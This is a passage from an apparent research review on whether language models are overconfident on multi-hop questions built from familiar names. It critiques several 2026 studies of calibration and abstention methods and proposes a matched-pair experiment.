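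A comparison within the obscure group avoids some of these problems, because fame varies little there. In that group, confidence was unrelated to fame (a correlation of −0.005), but the models were slightly more confident when they knew the answer (0.134). The second correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, but it is very unlikely to be chance. So models do have some access to whether they hold a particular fact, though on these questions its effect on confidence was much smaller than the gap between the famous and obscure groups, whose typical ratings were 5 and 3.

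Newer models show something similar when they compare names. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) first scored several thousand names by the share of 36 AI models that recognized each one. A model recognized a name if it could state a specific, correct fact about it that could not be guessed from the prompt. Li and Shi then showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names and asked each model which name it knew more about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or knew neither.

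Li and Shi ranked names by how much each of three models claimed to know about them. These rankings correlated at 0.90 or better with one another and at 0.53 to 0.61 with the recognition scores from all 36 models. Among the names that a model did know, its ranking had effectively no correlation with its own record (−0.09 to 0.04). Li and Shi conclude that a model's claims about what it knows reflect how well known a name is in general.

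The near-zero figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A model's record on a name came from a single answer, scored by how much of a reference text that answer covered. A model that knew a lot about someone but mentioned facts missing from the reference would score low. The record may therefore be a poor measure of how much the model knows. If so, even a model that judged its own knowledge perfectly would make judgments that didn't match its record.

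Li and Shi's other results are more favorable to the models. When a model's record showed that it knew only one name in a pair, it picked that name 63% to 74% of the time and the other 9% to 14%. In a smaller set of pairs, the name it did not know was the more famous one. The models claimed to know the famous name better in at most 9% of these cases and often replied that they knew neither. These percentages are rough because the set had only 14 to 69 pairs per model. Across 684 pairs that matched an invented name with one the model knew, a model preferred the invented name once.

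Recent models are therefore good at noticing when they do not know a name. The Karpathy error is different, because Claude knew who he was and lacked only the fact in the question. A test of which of two people a model knows more about cannot detect that error.

These studies suggest that models separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones more than they track degrees of fame. The models in Jeripity Venkata's study rated famous entities higher than obscure ones but did not grade them within either group. Ni and colleagues found that the fame of a film or song had little effect on confidence once the model had answered. Gemma 4's signal separated real names from invented ones but hardly varied with how famous the real ones were (a correlation of 0.09). The Polish Bielik model was an exception, with a correlation of 0.57. A coarse rating scale may also hide finer differences, since Gemini rated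 its confidence 5 out of 5 in 91% of its answers.

For simple questions, relying on recognition is reasonable. Brzezinka sorted Polish people and cities by page views and found that the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model answered correctly 6% of the time for the least-viewed tenth and 68% for the most-viewed tenth. A model that answers questions about famous people and declines those about obscure ones will be right far more often than one that does the reverse. When comparing famous people with obscure ones, fame is good evidence that a model holds the fact. Jeripity Venkata argues that nobody should trust a confident claim about Beethoven more than one about an obscure Irish poet just because Beethoven is famous, but this goes too far, because the result behind it comes from the obscure group alone.

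### A feeling of knowing in people

People also judge whether they know an answer partly by how familiar the question looks. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, showed this with arithmetic. Participants saw problems such as 24 × 36, some so often that they gradually memorized the answers. Each time, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. Retrieving paid more, but only if they quickly gave the right answer.

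Some new problems reused the numbers of a practised problem with a different operation. One such operation, called sharp, was invented for the experiment. To find 24 # 36, one adds the tens digits (2 + 3 = 5), adds the ones digits (4 + 6 = 10), multiplies the two sums and triples the result to get 150. Someone who had practised 24 × 36 = 864 would know both numbers well and have often seen them together, but could not have memorized the answer to 24 # 36.

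Problems that looked like practised ones gave people a false feeling of knowing the answer. Reder and Ritter concluded that this early feeling comes from the familiarity of the terms in the question, not from starting to recall the answer.

Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in a replication titled *Knowing we know before we know*, used the same 850-millisecond limit on these quick judgments and recorded brain activity. The 19 people they analyzed chose to retrieve answers more often as a problem became more familiar, and their choices distinguished well between answers they could and could not produce in time. Their brain responses to problems they went on to retrieve correctly already differed after about 200 milliseconds, long before they answered.

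Even so, people who chose to retrieve gave the right answer in time on only 20% to 45% of attempts, depending on the stage of the experiment. This apparent overconfidence may reflect the payoffs more than a mistaken feeling of knowing. A correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation 5, so trying to retrieve was worthwhile whenever the chance of success was above about 10%.

Another experiment separated familiarity with the question from access to the answer. Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, had people learn pairs of words and later recall the second word from the first. When people had already come across the first word in an unrelated task, they felt more strongly that they knew the answer but recalled it no more often. Producing the second word themselves while learning, instead of reading it,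 improved their recall but didn't make them feel surer of knowing it. With general-knowledge questions, however, earlier exposure to either the question or the answer raised the feeling of knowing.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity shapes the feeling of knowing first. If familiarity is high enough to prompt a search of memory, whatever comes to mind then shapes the feeling as well. A model's yes/no judgment resembles the early stage when made before it has written anything, and the later stage when made after it has written out its steps. The resemblance is in the pattern of errors, since none of this work compares the mechanisms in people and in networks.

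### From one familiar name to a composed question

None of the model experiments in this section used compositional questions, and Jeripity Venkata notes that nobody knows whether the confidence results extend to multi-step reasoning. The argument that they do depends on what information the recognition signal can contain.

The Johansson question has two familiar elements, the actress and the Summer Olympics. If recognizing either one helps to switch off the model's default of declining to answer, this question should switch it off at least as well as a simple one. But recognition indicates only that the model knows something about each element, not that it can get from Johansson to 1984 and from there to the host country.

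This is especially clear in the original prompt, where the actress's name comes before the Olympics. Ferrando and colleagues found the signal at the last token of a name. A signal that forms at "Johansson" cannot contain anything about the words that follow, and the model has to work out the year at one of those later words.

Recognition also loses its value as evidence when every question contains familiar names. A cue is useful only if it appears more often when the model would be right than when it would be wrong. Suppose a model would answer half of a set of simple questions correctly, and that it recognizes the name in 95% of those and in 20% of the rest. When it does recognize the name, its chance of being right rises from 50% to

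0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83

Suppose a model would get 10% of a set of composed questions about famous people right. It recognizes the names in nearly all of them, whether or not it can combine the facts, so recognizing a name leaves its chance of being right at 10%. If it had learned from simple questions to be 83% confident when it recognizes a name, it would be overconfident by 73 points. The pair of questions about Euler shows how this could happen in practice, because the familiarity of the names could not have indicated which of the two Claude Opus 4.5 would get wrong without written steps.

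The results of Ni and colleagues suggest another way a model can make a confident mistake on a composed question. One example is the question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the tennis player Venus Williams was born?" She was born in 1980, when Moscow hosted the Games, so the answer is the Soviet Union. But Williams is American and won Olympic gold medals for the United States, so her name and that country appear together in a great deal of text about the Olympics. A model that failed to combine the facts might well answer "the United States", and the strong association between the two names would raise the probability it gave to that answer. The same kind of association makes a lucky guess possible on the Johansson question.

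Recognition may not be the only signal involved. In the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature, at a token after the question, that responds to text about things unknown or undisclosed. Given one question the model would answer correctly and one it would get wrong, the feature distinguished them about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because it forms after the model has read the whole question, it could in principle reflect trouble combining facts, but the researchers tested it only on simple questions.

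A model may still decline a question that contains familiar names. In *Composition Collapse*, Qwen2.5-7B often declined the historical questions, which concerned events as familiar as the moon landing, when asked plainly, but rarely when the prompt asked for reasoning. The form of the prompt can therefore matter more than the names.

A direct test would take composed questions whose component facts a model knows and compare how active the recognition features are on the questions it gets right and on those it gets wrong. If the features are equally active in both and the model declines no more often when it is about to fail, the inference holds. Suppressing the features on the questions it gets wrong would then show whether they kept it from declining. Until someone does this, the best evidence comes from studies that measure confidence on composed questions without examining the model's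 internals.

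## Evidence on confidence in composed answers

Few studies have measured how confident models are on composed questions. Matta and colleagues found that a model was often more confident in its answer to a whole two-hop question than in its answer to the second hop alone. Yu and colleagues counted how often a model declined to answer. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, supplied the component facts of three-hop questions one at a time and tracked how confident the answers sounded. Lathkar argues that a single confirmed fact can make a model's wrong answers more fluent and more certain, because the model starts from that fact and fills in the remaining steps from memory. Lathkar calls this anchored confabulation.

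A familiar name might have the same effect. A model that easily recalls that Johansson was born in 1984 still has to find the host, much like a model that has just read the year in its prompt. But Lathkar did not vary how familiar the names were, so this is an inference.

### How Lathkar scored confidence

The questions came from MuSiQue, a set of two- to four-hop questions that includes the answer to every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them using retrieval, in which a search system adds passages to the prompt. The ordinary system supplied the five passages most similar to the question. A second system also searched a graph of entities and their relations, which makes it easier to follow a chain of entities.

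Lathkar read confidence from the wording of the ordinary system's answer. An answer counts as more confident if it has fewer hedges, such as "I believe", and a higher density of names. "Seoul, South Korea" would rate above "I believe it was somewhere in Asia". Lathkar then separated the questions on which the graph system's answer shared more words with the reference answer from all the others. If C₁ is the confidence of an ordinary answer on a question where the graph system did better, and C₀ is its confidence on any other question, then

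score = P(C₁ > C₀)

with ties counting as half. At 0.5, confidence is unrelated to whether the graph system did better. A useful confidence signal should score below 0.5, because the model should sound less sure where its answer left room for improvement. A score above 0.5 means that it sounds surer there.

This is a poor measure of overconfidence. Hedges and names do not give a probability that can be compared with accuracy. The grouping also does not separate right answers from wrong ones, since "the others" includes questions on which both systems were equally wrong. Across all 500 MuSiQue questions, 1.2% of the ordinary answers matched the reference exactly, and the average word overlap was 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. Either the model was nearly always wrong, or it wrote long sentences that scored badly even when they contained the right answer.

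### Adding the facts one at a time

The main experiment used 160 three-hop questions, and the graph system had done better on 99 of them. Lathkar put the ordinary passages in the prompt, added the answers to the first one, two or three steps, and scored the model's new answers each time. The top row of the table gives the main result, and the other rows give variations.

| Model and measure | No facts | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
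|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Sonnet, same answers, fuller measure | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.492 | 0.551 |
| Sonnet, no passages in the prompt | 0.594 | 0.534 | 0.522 | 0.541 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.533 |
| Haiku, same answers, fuller measure | 0.614 | 0.662 | 0.565 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.583 |

The case for anchored confabulation rests on a small rise, from 0.613 to 0.656. Lathkar's significance tests compare each score with 0.5, not with the previous score. With groups of 99 and 61 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.045, which is about the size of the rise. Repeating the run may have changed the score by more than this. The fuller measure, which also counts phrases such as "I cannot determine" and checks whether the answer mentions the names in the question, gave 0.702 on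 the answers from Lathkar's main run. It gave 0.616 on the answers from this experiment with no facts added, although the model, questions and type of retrieval were the same.

The rise also depends on the model and the measure. One added fact raised the score in only two of the six rows. Haiku's score peaked at one fact by the fuller measure and at two by the simpler one. When GPT-4o retrieved its own evidence in repeated rounds, its score fell from 0.575 to 0.557 after the first round.

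A more serious problem is that Lathkar kept the grouping from the run with no added facts. If the model got a question wrong in that run but answers it correctly and confidently after a fact is added, the question stays in the group where the graph system did better, so the model's justified confidence raises the score. The tables for this experiment don't report accuracy at each step, so a reader cannot tell whether one added fact made the model more confident in wrong answers or in right ones.

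Lathkar concludes from the fall to 0.536 that missing facts cause the misplaced confidence, since the model no longer shows it when given all the facts. But the answer to the last step of a three-hop question is also the answer to the whole question, so a prompt with all three facts already contained the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could have combined the facts itself.

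### Stronger models, a proposed law and a humility prompt

On the same three-hop questions with no added facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.582 on the fuller measure, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.702 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.731. Lathkar takes this to mean that more capable models make up answers more confidently. GPT-4o scored 0.527 on 77 of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.438 on 32. Across the five models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a public rating of general ability.

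Five models are too few to establish a trend, and they come from only three companies. Lathkar's p-value of 0.037 for the correlation relies on an approximation that is unreliable for so few points. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, 5 match the ability ranking at least as closely as the observed ordering does, and another 5 match the reversed ranking that closely, so the exact p-value is 10/120, or 0.083.

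A higher score does not mean more overconfidence, either. Haiku, the smaller model, had the lower score, but 86% of its wrong answers counted as highly confident, compared with 48% of Sonnet's. Its score was lower because its confidence was spread more evenly over the two groups of questions.

Lathkar also proposes a law for the number of confirmed facts, k*, at which the score should peak on a question with n hops:

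k*(n) = ⌊n/3⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, so the formula gives 0 for two hops, 1 for three or four, and 2 for six. Lathkar counts four predictions as confirmed, but the evidence supports fewer. The law was proposed to explain the three-hop peak, so that peak does not test it. Two-hop questions showed no peak, as predicted, although their score started high at 0.682. On four-hop questions, the score fell from 0.672 to 0.649 with one fact, where the law predicts a weak rise. Nobody has tested six-hop questions. Haiku's peak at two facts also shows that k* would have to depend on the model as well as on n.

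Lathkar tested whether a prompt could reduce the effect by telling the model how many facts it had and lacked, and to express uncertainty about the missing ones. With one fact, GPT-4o scored 0.538 with this instruction, and Claude Sonnet scored 0.656 without it. GPT-4o had scored 0.527 with neither the instruction nor any added facts, so the gap may be entirely due to the difference between the models.

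GPT-4o also rated its own confidence out of five in this part of the study, the only part where Lathkar used stated confidence. The ratings scored 0.730 with no facts and 0.684 with one. They seem badly misplaced, but they fell when the model received a fact, which is the opposite of anchoring. The grouping was again based on Claude Sonnet's answers. GPT-4o did much better than Sonnet on MuSiQue with ordinary retrieval, so some of its high ratings may have been justified on questions that Sonnet got wrong.

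The original pattern was also hard to reproduce. On 200 fresh three-hop questions from another part of MuSiQue, the score was 0.531, indistinguishable from chance. Lathkar attributes this to shorter reference answers, which averaged 1.3 words, compared with 4.2 for the original questions, and made word overlap less reliable. That is plausible, but it also gives reason to distrust word overlap on the original questions. On two-hop questions from another test, HotpotQA, the score was 0.448, so confidence was not misplaced there in the way Lathkar describes.

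The closest test of answering from memory was to remove the passages. Without them, Sonnet's confidence on the three-hop questions averaged 0.88 where the graph system had done better and 0.87 elsewhere, compared with 0.61 and 0.52 with the passages. The model then hedged little, and its confidence hardly differed between the two groups. This fits the idea that models answer composed questions from memory too confidently, but the scores describe only how the answers were worded.

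### Are models overconfident on anything hard?

Composed questions are hard for models that answer immediately, and difficulty alone can explain overconfidence on hard questions. In the 1970s, psychologists documented a hard-easy effect in which people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. This happens because confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

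Models show the same effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave several tests to 11 models from 2025 and earlier and asked for the probability that each answer was right. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right on average. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

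These tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which only difficulty changes. Each prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true chance. For the 1-year range, the models reported 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they reported 80.5%, but the true figure was 92.0%.

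Between those two ranges, the true chance rose by 82.4 points and confidence by 46.3, or 0.56 points of confidence for each point of accuracy. If composed questions followed the same line, a model that got 10% of them right would report about 34% confidence and be overconfident by about 24 points. A model that averaged its confidence in two well-known parts, as in the first section's example, would report 95% and be overconfident by 85 points. A gap of about 24 points on composed questions would therefore not be evidence that familiar parts mislead the model, but a gap of 70 or 80 points would be.

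The line is only a rough guide. In LifeEval, it is obvious that a one-year range is harder to hit than a 20-year range. The wording of a composed question may not reveal how hard it is, as the two questions about Euler showed, so the ordinary hard-easy effect could be larger for composed questions. The effect also varies between models. For every 10 points of added difficulty on LifeEval, overconfidence grew by about 7 points in the chat models and by less than 2 in the reasoning models.

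In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), 12 models estimated their chance of success on standard and hard tasks. Confidence minus accuracy was higher on the hard tasks for all 12 models. It ranged from −3 points for Claude to 41 points for a small Qwen model on the standard tasks, and from 20 to 63 points on the hard tasks.

The hard-easy effect cannot explain Lathkar's scores above 0.5, however. Under that effect, a model still becomes less confident as questions get harder, but by too little. If confidence really rose where the answers were worse, there would have to be another cause, but the weaknesses in Lathkar's grouping make it unclear whether confidence did rise.

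### Are models overconfident in anything they wrote?

A model may also trust an answer because it appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They placed the answer in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's, and changed nothing else of substance. They presented each of the four options in turn, regardless of which one the model would have chosen, to get ratings for both right and wrong answers.

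On a general-knowledge test, the models' percentage ratings were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. On a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points. The bias also appeared on arithmetic word problems and questions about common misconceptions, but it was smaller on both scales.

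The ratings were still too high when the answer came from the user. The ratings for the four options should add up to 100%, because exactly one is right. The totals ranged from 198% to 315% for the model's own answers and from 135% to 243% for the user's, depending on how the researchers asked.

This bias would inflate ratings on both simple and composed questions. It could explain why models are more overconfident on composed questions only if it were stronger there, and the arithmetic problems, which also take several steps, show no consistent sign of that. It also can't explain high confidence before the model has answered, and it does not affect a measure such as Lathkar's, which counts hedges and names without asking for a judgment.

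A model's confidence rating may reflect whether it will stand by an answer more than whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer and rate their confidence, then later let them either give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the ratings predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the model gave it to the user, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In four models answering without extended reasoning, verbal ratings scored 0.53 to 0.65 at predicting correctness and 0.05 to 0.26 higher at predicting whether the model would give the answer. Token probabilities, after a correction for their overall level, predicted correctness better than the ratings did, scoring 0.62 to 0.80.

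Part of this gap would appear even if ratings reflected only correctness, because if a model declines whenever its rating is low, its ratings will predict declining well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer, but it predicted correctness at near chance. So a high rating on a composed question may mostly indicate that the model will answer rather than decline.

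### Does longer reasoning raise confidence?

Writing out the steps lets a model combine facts, but a long argument for a wrong answer might also make the model more confident in it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a model settles on an answer early and that the text it writes afterward mostly supports that answer. If so, a model that wrote the wrong birth year while answering a composed question would grow more confident with each sound step based on that year.

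One study tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 questions designed to mislead, such as counting problems and false syllogisms, using prompts that asked for anything from no reasoning to several complete attempts with checking. Accuracy rose from 46.1% with no reasoning to 73.9% with the most, while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, therefore fell from 49 points to about 25.

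Hiremath and Hiremath nevertheless report that calibration error was worst with brief reasoning, their main evidence that reasoning can harm calibration. Their calibration errors cannot be right. Calibration error ignores whether each gap between confidence and accuracy is positive or negative, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap. Yet for answers given without reasoning, they report an overall gap of 0.49 and a calibration error of 0.044. Their data are also thin, since only 574 of 1,368 replies contained a usable answer and rating. Replies from a model that hedges when unsure would be overrepresented among those discarded.

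In contrast, Michael and colleagues found that on LifeEval, the stated confidence of the five models sold as reasoning models had a correlation of 0.94 with the true chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for the other six. The two groups differ in more than how long they reason, but these results don't suggest that reasoning is the main source of overconfidence. Reasoning may still make particular errors harder to spot. In one of Hiremath and Hiremath's syllogisms, the model gave the same wrong answer with full confidence both without reasoning and with brief reasoning.

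### Calibrated on average, overconfident on composed questions

Each of these studies reports averages, which can hide a failure on composed questions. The first section gave the extreme case of a model that states the same confidence on every question. The problem remains when a model's confidence is informative. Suppose a model reports 90% when it recognizes the names in a question and 40% when it doesn't, and that a test has 1,000 questions:

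| Questions | Number | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-fact, familiar names | 450 | 90% | 445 | 98.9% |
| Composed, familiar names | 50 | 90% | 5 | 10% |
| Single-fact, unfamiliar names | 500 | 40% | 200 | 40% |

The model reports 90% confidence on 500 questions and gets 450 right. It reports 40% on another 500 and gets 200 right. Its calibration error is therefore zero, and its confidence separates easier questions from harder ones. However, 50 of the questions in the 90% group are composed, and on these the model is overconfident by 80 points. The calibration error doesn't show this because the model is underconfident by 8.9 points on the other 450 questions, which cancels the overconfidence when all 500 are averaged.

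If half of the 500 questions with familiar names were composed, the same model would get about 272 of the 500 right, or 54%, while still reporting 90% confidence. Its calibration error would rise from zero to about 0.18. We can therefore learn little about composed questions from a published calibration error unless the researchers report those questions separately.

### A test that would separate the explanations

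No published study seems to have varied the fame of the names in composed questions while holding accuracy on those questions fixed. Without such a study, it is unclear whether overconfidence on these questions comes from the familiar names or only from the difficulty of the questions.

Such a test would start with matched pairs of questions. For example, one question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Adele was born. She was born in 1988, when Seoul hosted the Games, so the answer is South Korea. The other question would ask the same about a little-known British singer born in 1988. The two questions have the same wording, bridge entity (1988), second hop and answer, and differ only in how familiar the singer is.

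The model would have to show that it knows both facts needed to answer each question, by answering several paraphrases as in *Composition Collapse*. This check matters most for the little-known singer, whose birth year the model may have guessed. Without it, the model's confidence could differ only because it knows more about Adele.

Shortcuts are harder to remove evenly, because searching training text for names that occur together, as Yang and colleagues did, would discard many more famous people than obscure ones. It would be fairer to ask each question again with the name replaced by "a singer" and drop both members of a pair if the model still answers correctly. The researchers should also exclude people with evident ties to the host country. Questions that use numbers as bridges, like Greenblatt's, would help too.

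To hold accuracy fixed, the researchers would ask each question many times and choose famous and obscure question sets with the same success rate. They should match the sets on one batch of attempts and measure accuracy again on a fresh batch. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time will miss it on all 20 of 20 attempts about 12% of the time, so matching on a single batch would partly select for luck.

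The same test needs single-fact questions of equal difficulty. If the model gets 10% of the composed questions right, the comparison set should consist of single facts that it gets right 10% of the time, half about famous people and half about obscure ones. An example would be the name of a famous singer's primary school. The competing explanations then predict different patterns of confidence across sets with equal accuracy:

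| What drives confidence | Famous against obscure names | Composed against single-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | Higher for famous names | No difference |
| Confidence in the component facts | No difference, if the model is equally sure of the facts | Higher for composed questions |
| Difficulty alone (the hard-easy effect) | No difference | No difference |
| Trust in its own answers | No difference | No difference |
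| Length of written reasoning | No difference at equal length | Higher wherever the model writes more |

The experiment would measure the model's confidence before it answers, using the yes/no judgment, and again afterwards, using a rating and the token probabilities. Each measurement should come from a separate conversation, since Kim and Kang showed how much earlier text can change the result. Presenting each answer once as the model's own and once as the user's would measure the bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. If that bias explains the overconfidence, the model should show no extra confidence before answering, and its confidence should drop when the answer is presented as the user's. These predictions distinguish the bias from the hard-easy effect. Letting the model choose at the end whether to answer or decline, as in Kumaran's study, would show whether higher confidence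 leads it to give users more wrong answers.

The researchers would run everything twice, once with the model answering immediately and once with it writing out steps. If familiar names mislead models mainly because models cannot combine facts in one pass, their confidence before answering should exceed their accuracy by far more when they must answer immediately. When they expect to write out steps and do so, most of that confidence should be justified.

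About 200 pairs would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points, if the difference in confidence within pairs has a standard deviation of 25 points. Suitable questions would be harder to find for the newest models, which answer many two-hop questions correctly at once. Testing them would require longer chains, such as the question that began with Einstein's birthplace, which GPT-6 Astra answered correctly 20% of the time.

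## Ways to bring confidence into line

A method can correct a model's confidence without settling which of these explanations is right. It needs only a signal that differs between the composed questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Training a model to combine facts, as Yu and colleagues did with Qwen2.5, removes some of the failures. The methods in this section mostly try instead to lower the model's confidence, or make it decline to answer, where a failure is likely.

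### Declining when two routes disagree

One way to check a model's answer is to ask the same question in two ways. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, get a direct answer from a model and then ask it the question again as a list of sub-questions, with placeholders for earlier answers. Another model compares the two final answers. If they mean the same thing, the user gets the direct answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know".

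GPT-5.1, for example, was asked what year work began on the second longest road tunnel in the world. Its direct answer was 2002. Through the sub-questions, it identified the Yamate Tunnel and then gave 1992, which is correct. Because the two answers differ, the method declines to answer. It also declines when the answers differ but the direct one is right. Asked directly for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly gave the Wilshire Grand Center, but through the sub-questions it identified California and then gave the Salesforce Tower.

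Nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.1, answered from memory 1,433 questions drawn from six sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the sub-questions, and the researchers checked every list by hand. The models received the sub-questions either together in one prompt or one at a time in separate calls. The table shows accuracy on two of the sets and by how many points each version raised or lowered it.

| Model | Bamboogle, direct | Together | One at a time | MuSiQue, direct | Together | One at a time |
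|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | +18.5 | +26.7 | 9.2% | +7.0 | +7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.7% | +26.8 | +29.3 | 23.0% | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6% | +3.2 | +2.4 | 53.9% | +0.4 | −7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | +1.6 | +1.5 | 47.5% | +5.0 | −2.0 |

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have internalized the steps. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.1 is that it ran at medium reasoning effort, so it could write out its own steps before giving its "direct" answer. Sub-questions add little to a chain of thought that already contains them. On this explanation, a disagreement between the direct answer and the one reached through sub-questions means that two written chains of reasoning arrived at different facts, not that the model failed to combine facts in a single pass.

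### How well disagreement finds errors

Madhwal and colleagues score each method on how well it detects wrong direct answers. Precision is the share of declined answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method declined. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. They also report AUROC, which for a yes/no rule like this one is the average of the share of wrong answers declined and the share of right answers kept. Random guessing would score 0.5 on AUROC.

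The main alternative is to ask the model "Are you sure?" about its direct answer. The table gives results for GPT-5.1 with the sub-questions asked together. It also includes the F1 score for declining every question, which follows from the model's accuracy.

| Question set | F1, decline everything | F1, "Are you sure?" | F1, disagreement | AUROC, "Are you sure?" | AUROC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
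| Bamboogle | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Mintaka | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| HotpotQA | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| CRAG | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| FRAMES | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| MuSiQue | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Disagreement clearly beats the other methods on Bamboogle, HotpotQA and MuSiQue but is beaten on CRAG. F1 overstates its performance where a model is usually wrong. Qwen3-8B's F1 is between 0.87 and 0.93 on the six sets, but declining to answer every question would score within 0.03 of that on each. AUROC is the fairer measure there, and Qwen3-8B's ranges from 0.65 to 0.82.

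The published rates allow a rough count for GPT-5.1 on the 282 MuSiQue questions.

| Direct answer | Both routes agree | Routes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 128 | 24 |
| Wrong | 55 | 75 |

GPT-5.1 would raise its accuracy from 54% to 70% by answering only when its direct answer matches the one it reaches through sub-questions. This method misses the 55 wrong answers on which both routes agree. For example, a model that puts Tesla's age at death at 85 will name astatine, element 85, by either route. Also asking "Are you sure?" catches some of these errors. On CRAG, declining to answer when either check raised a doubt lifted F1 from 0.53 to 0.75.

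Asking the same question repeatedly is a much weaker test than comparing answers reached by different routes. Madhwal and colleagues sampled seven direct answers from each model and withheld an answer unless at least four agreed. On MuSiQue, this caught 5% of GPT-5.1's errors because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Checking for disagreement between routes caught 59%.

Declining to answer when the two routes disagree also discards correct answers that only the sub-questions found. On Bamboogle, Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer by both routes to 50 of 123 questions, and about 35 of those answers were right. Through the sub-questions alone, it got 72 right. A user of a weaker model who can tolerate errors is better off taking the answer from the sub-questions than having the model decline. The scores above do not count the lost correct answers because they judge only the direct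 answer.

All these results depend on good sub-questions. Madhwal and colleagues concede that weaker models often cannot write them reliably, so a stronger model or a person has to write them instead.

### A score for each piece of evidence

The method in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) gives each fact its own confidence score, whereas comparing final answers cannot show which fact is wrong. The model is prompted to write its evidence as triplets of subject, relation and object before it answers. For this report's opening example, the triplets would be (Scarlett Johansson, year of birth, 1984) and (1984 Summer Olympics, host country, United States).

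In the most dependable version, the model answers the question ten times with some randomness. The method keeps the set of triplets that appears most often and sets the confidence in each triplet to the share of the ten replies that contain it. If six replies put Johansson's birth in 1984 and the others in 1985, the 1984 triplet gets 0.6. The method scores the most common answer the same way.

Ishii and colleagues tested this on 1,000 Japanese questions of two or three hops, and saw the same pattern on 300 English ones. The table covers the Japanese questions. Its last three rows show how well a score identifies right answers that rest on wrong evidence, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers scored each answer's evidence by its least certain triplet.

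| Measure | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, ten replies | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.107 |
| Calibration error, model states a number for each triplet | 0.297 | 0.316 | 0.508 |
| Calibration error, model states one number for the whole chain | 0.295 | 0.285 | 0.516 |
| Spotting wrong evidence, from the triplet scores | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Spotting wrong evidence, from the answer's score | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
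| Spotting wrong evidence, from the whole-chain score | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The calibration advantage is fragile. After Ishii and colleagues rescaled every method's scores using other questions with known answers, a single score for the whole chain was better calibrated for GPT-4.1-mini (0.064 against 0.139) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.093 against 0.145). The advantage in spotting wrong evidence is more robust, and it matters more here because a right answer based on wrong evidence is usually a guess or a shortcut. Such answers made up 31% of cases in an earlier analysis of the same question set. However, a third of the questions have yes/no answers, which makes lucky answers more common than they would be on a question about an Olympic host.

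Having models write the evidence first also changed how well calibrated their confidence in the answer itself was. Compared with asking for the answer alone, it cut calibration error from 0.23 to 0.17 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.42 to 0.24 for Llama 4 Maverick, but raised it from 0.14 to 0.16 for Phi-4. The gains came partly from the models answering more questions correctly, which brought their accuracy closer to their confidence.

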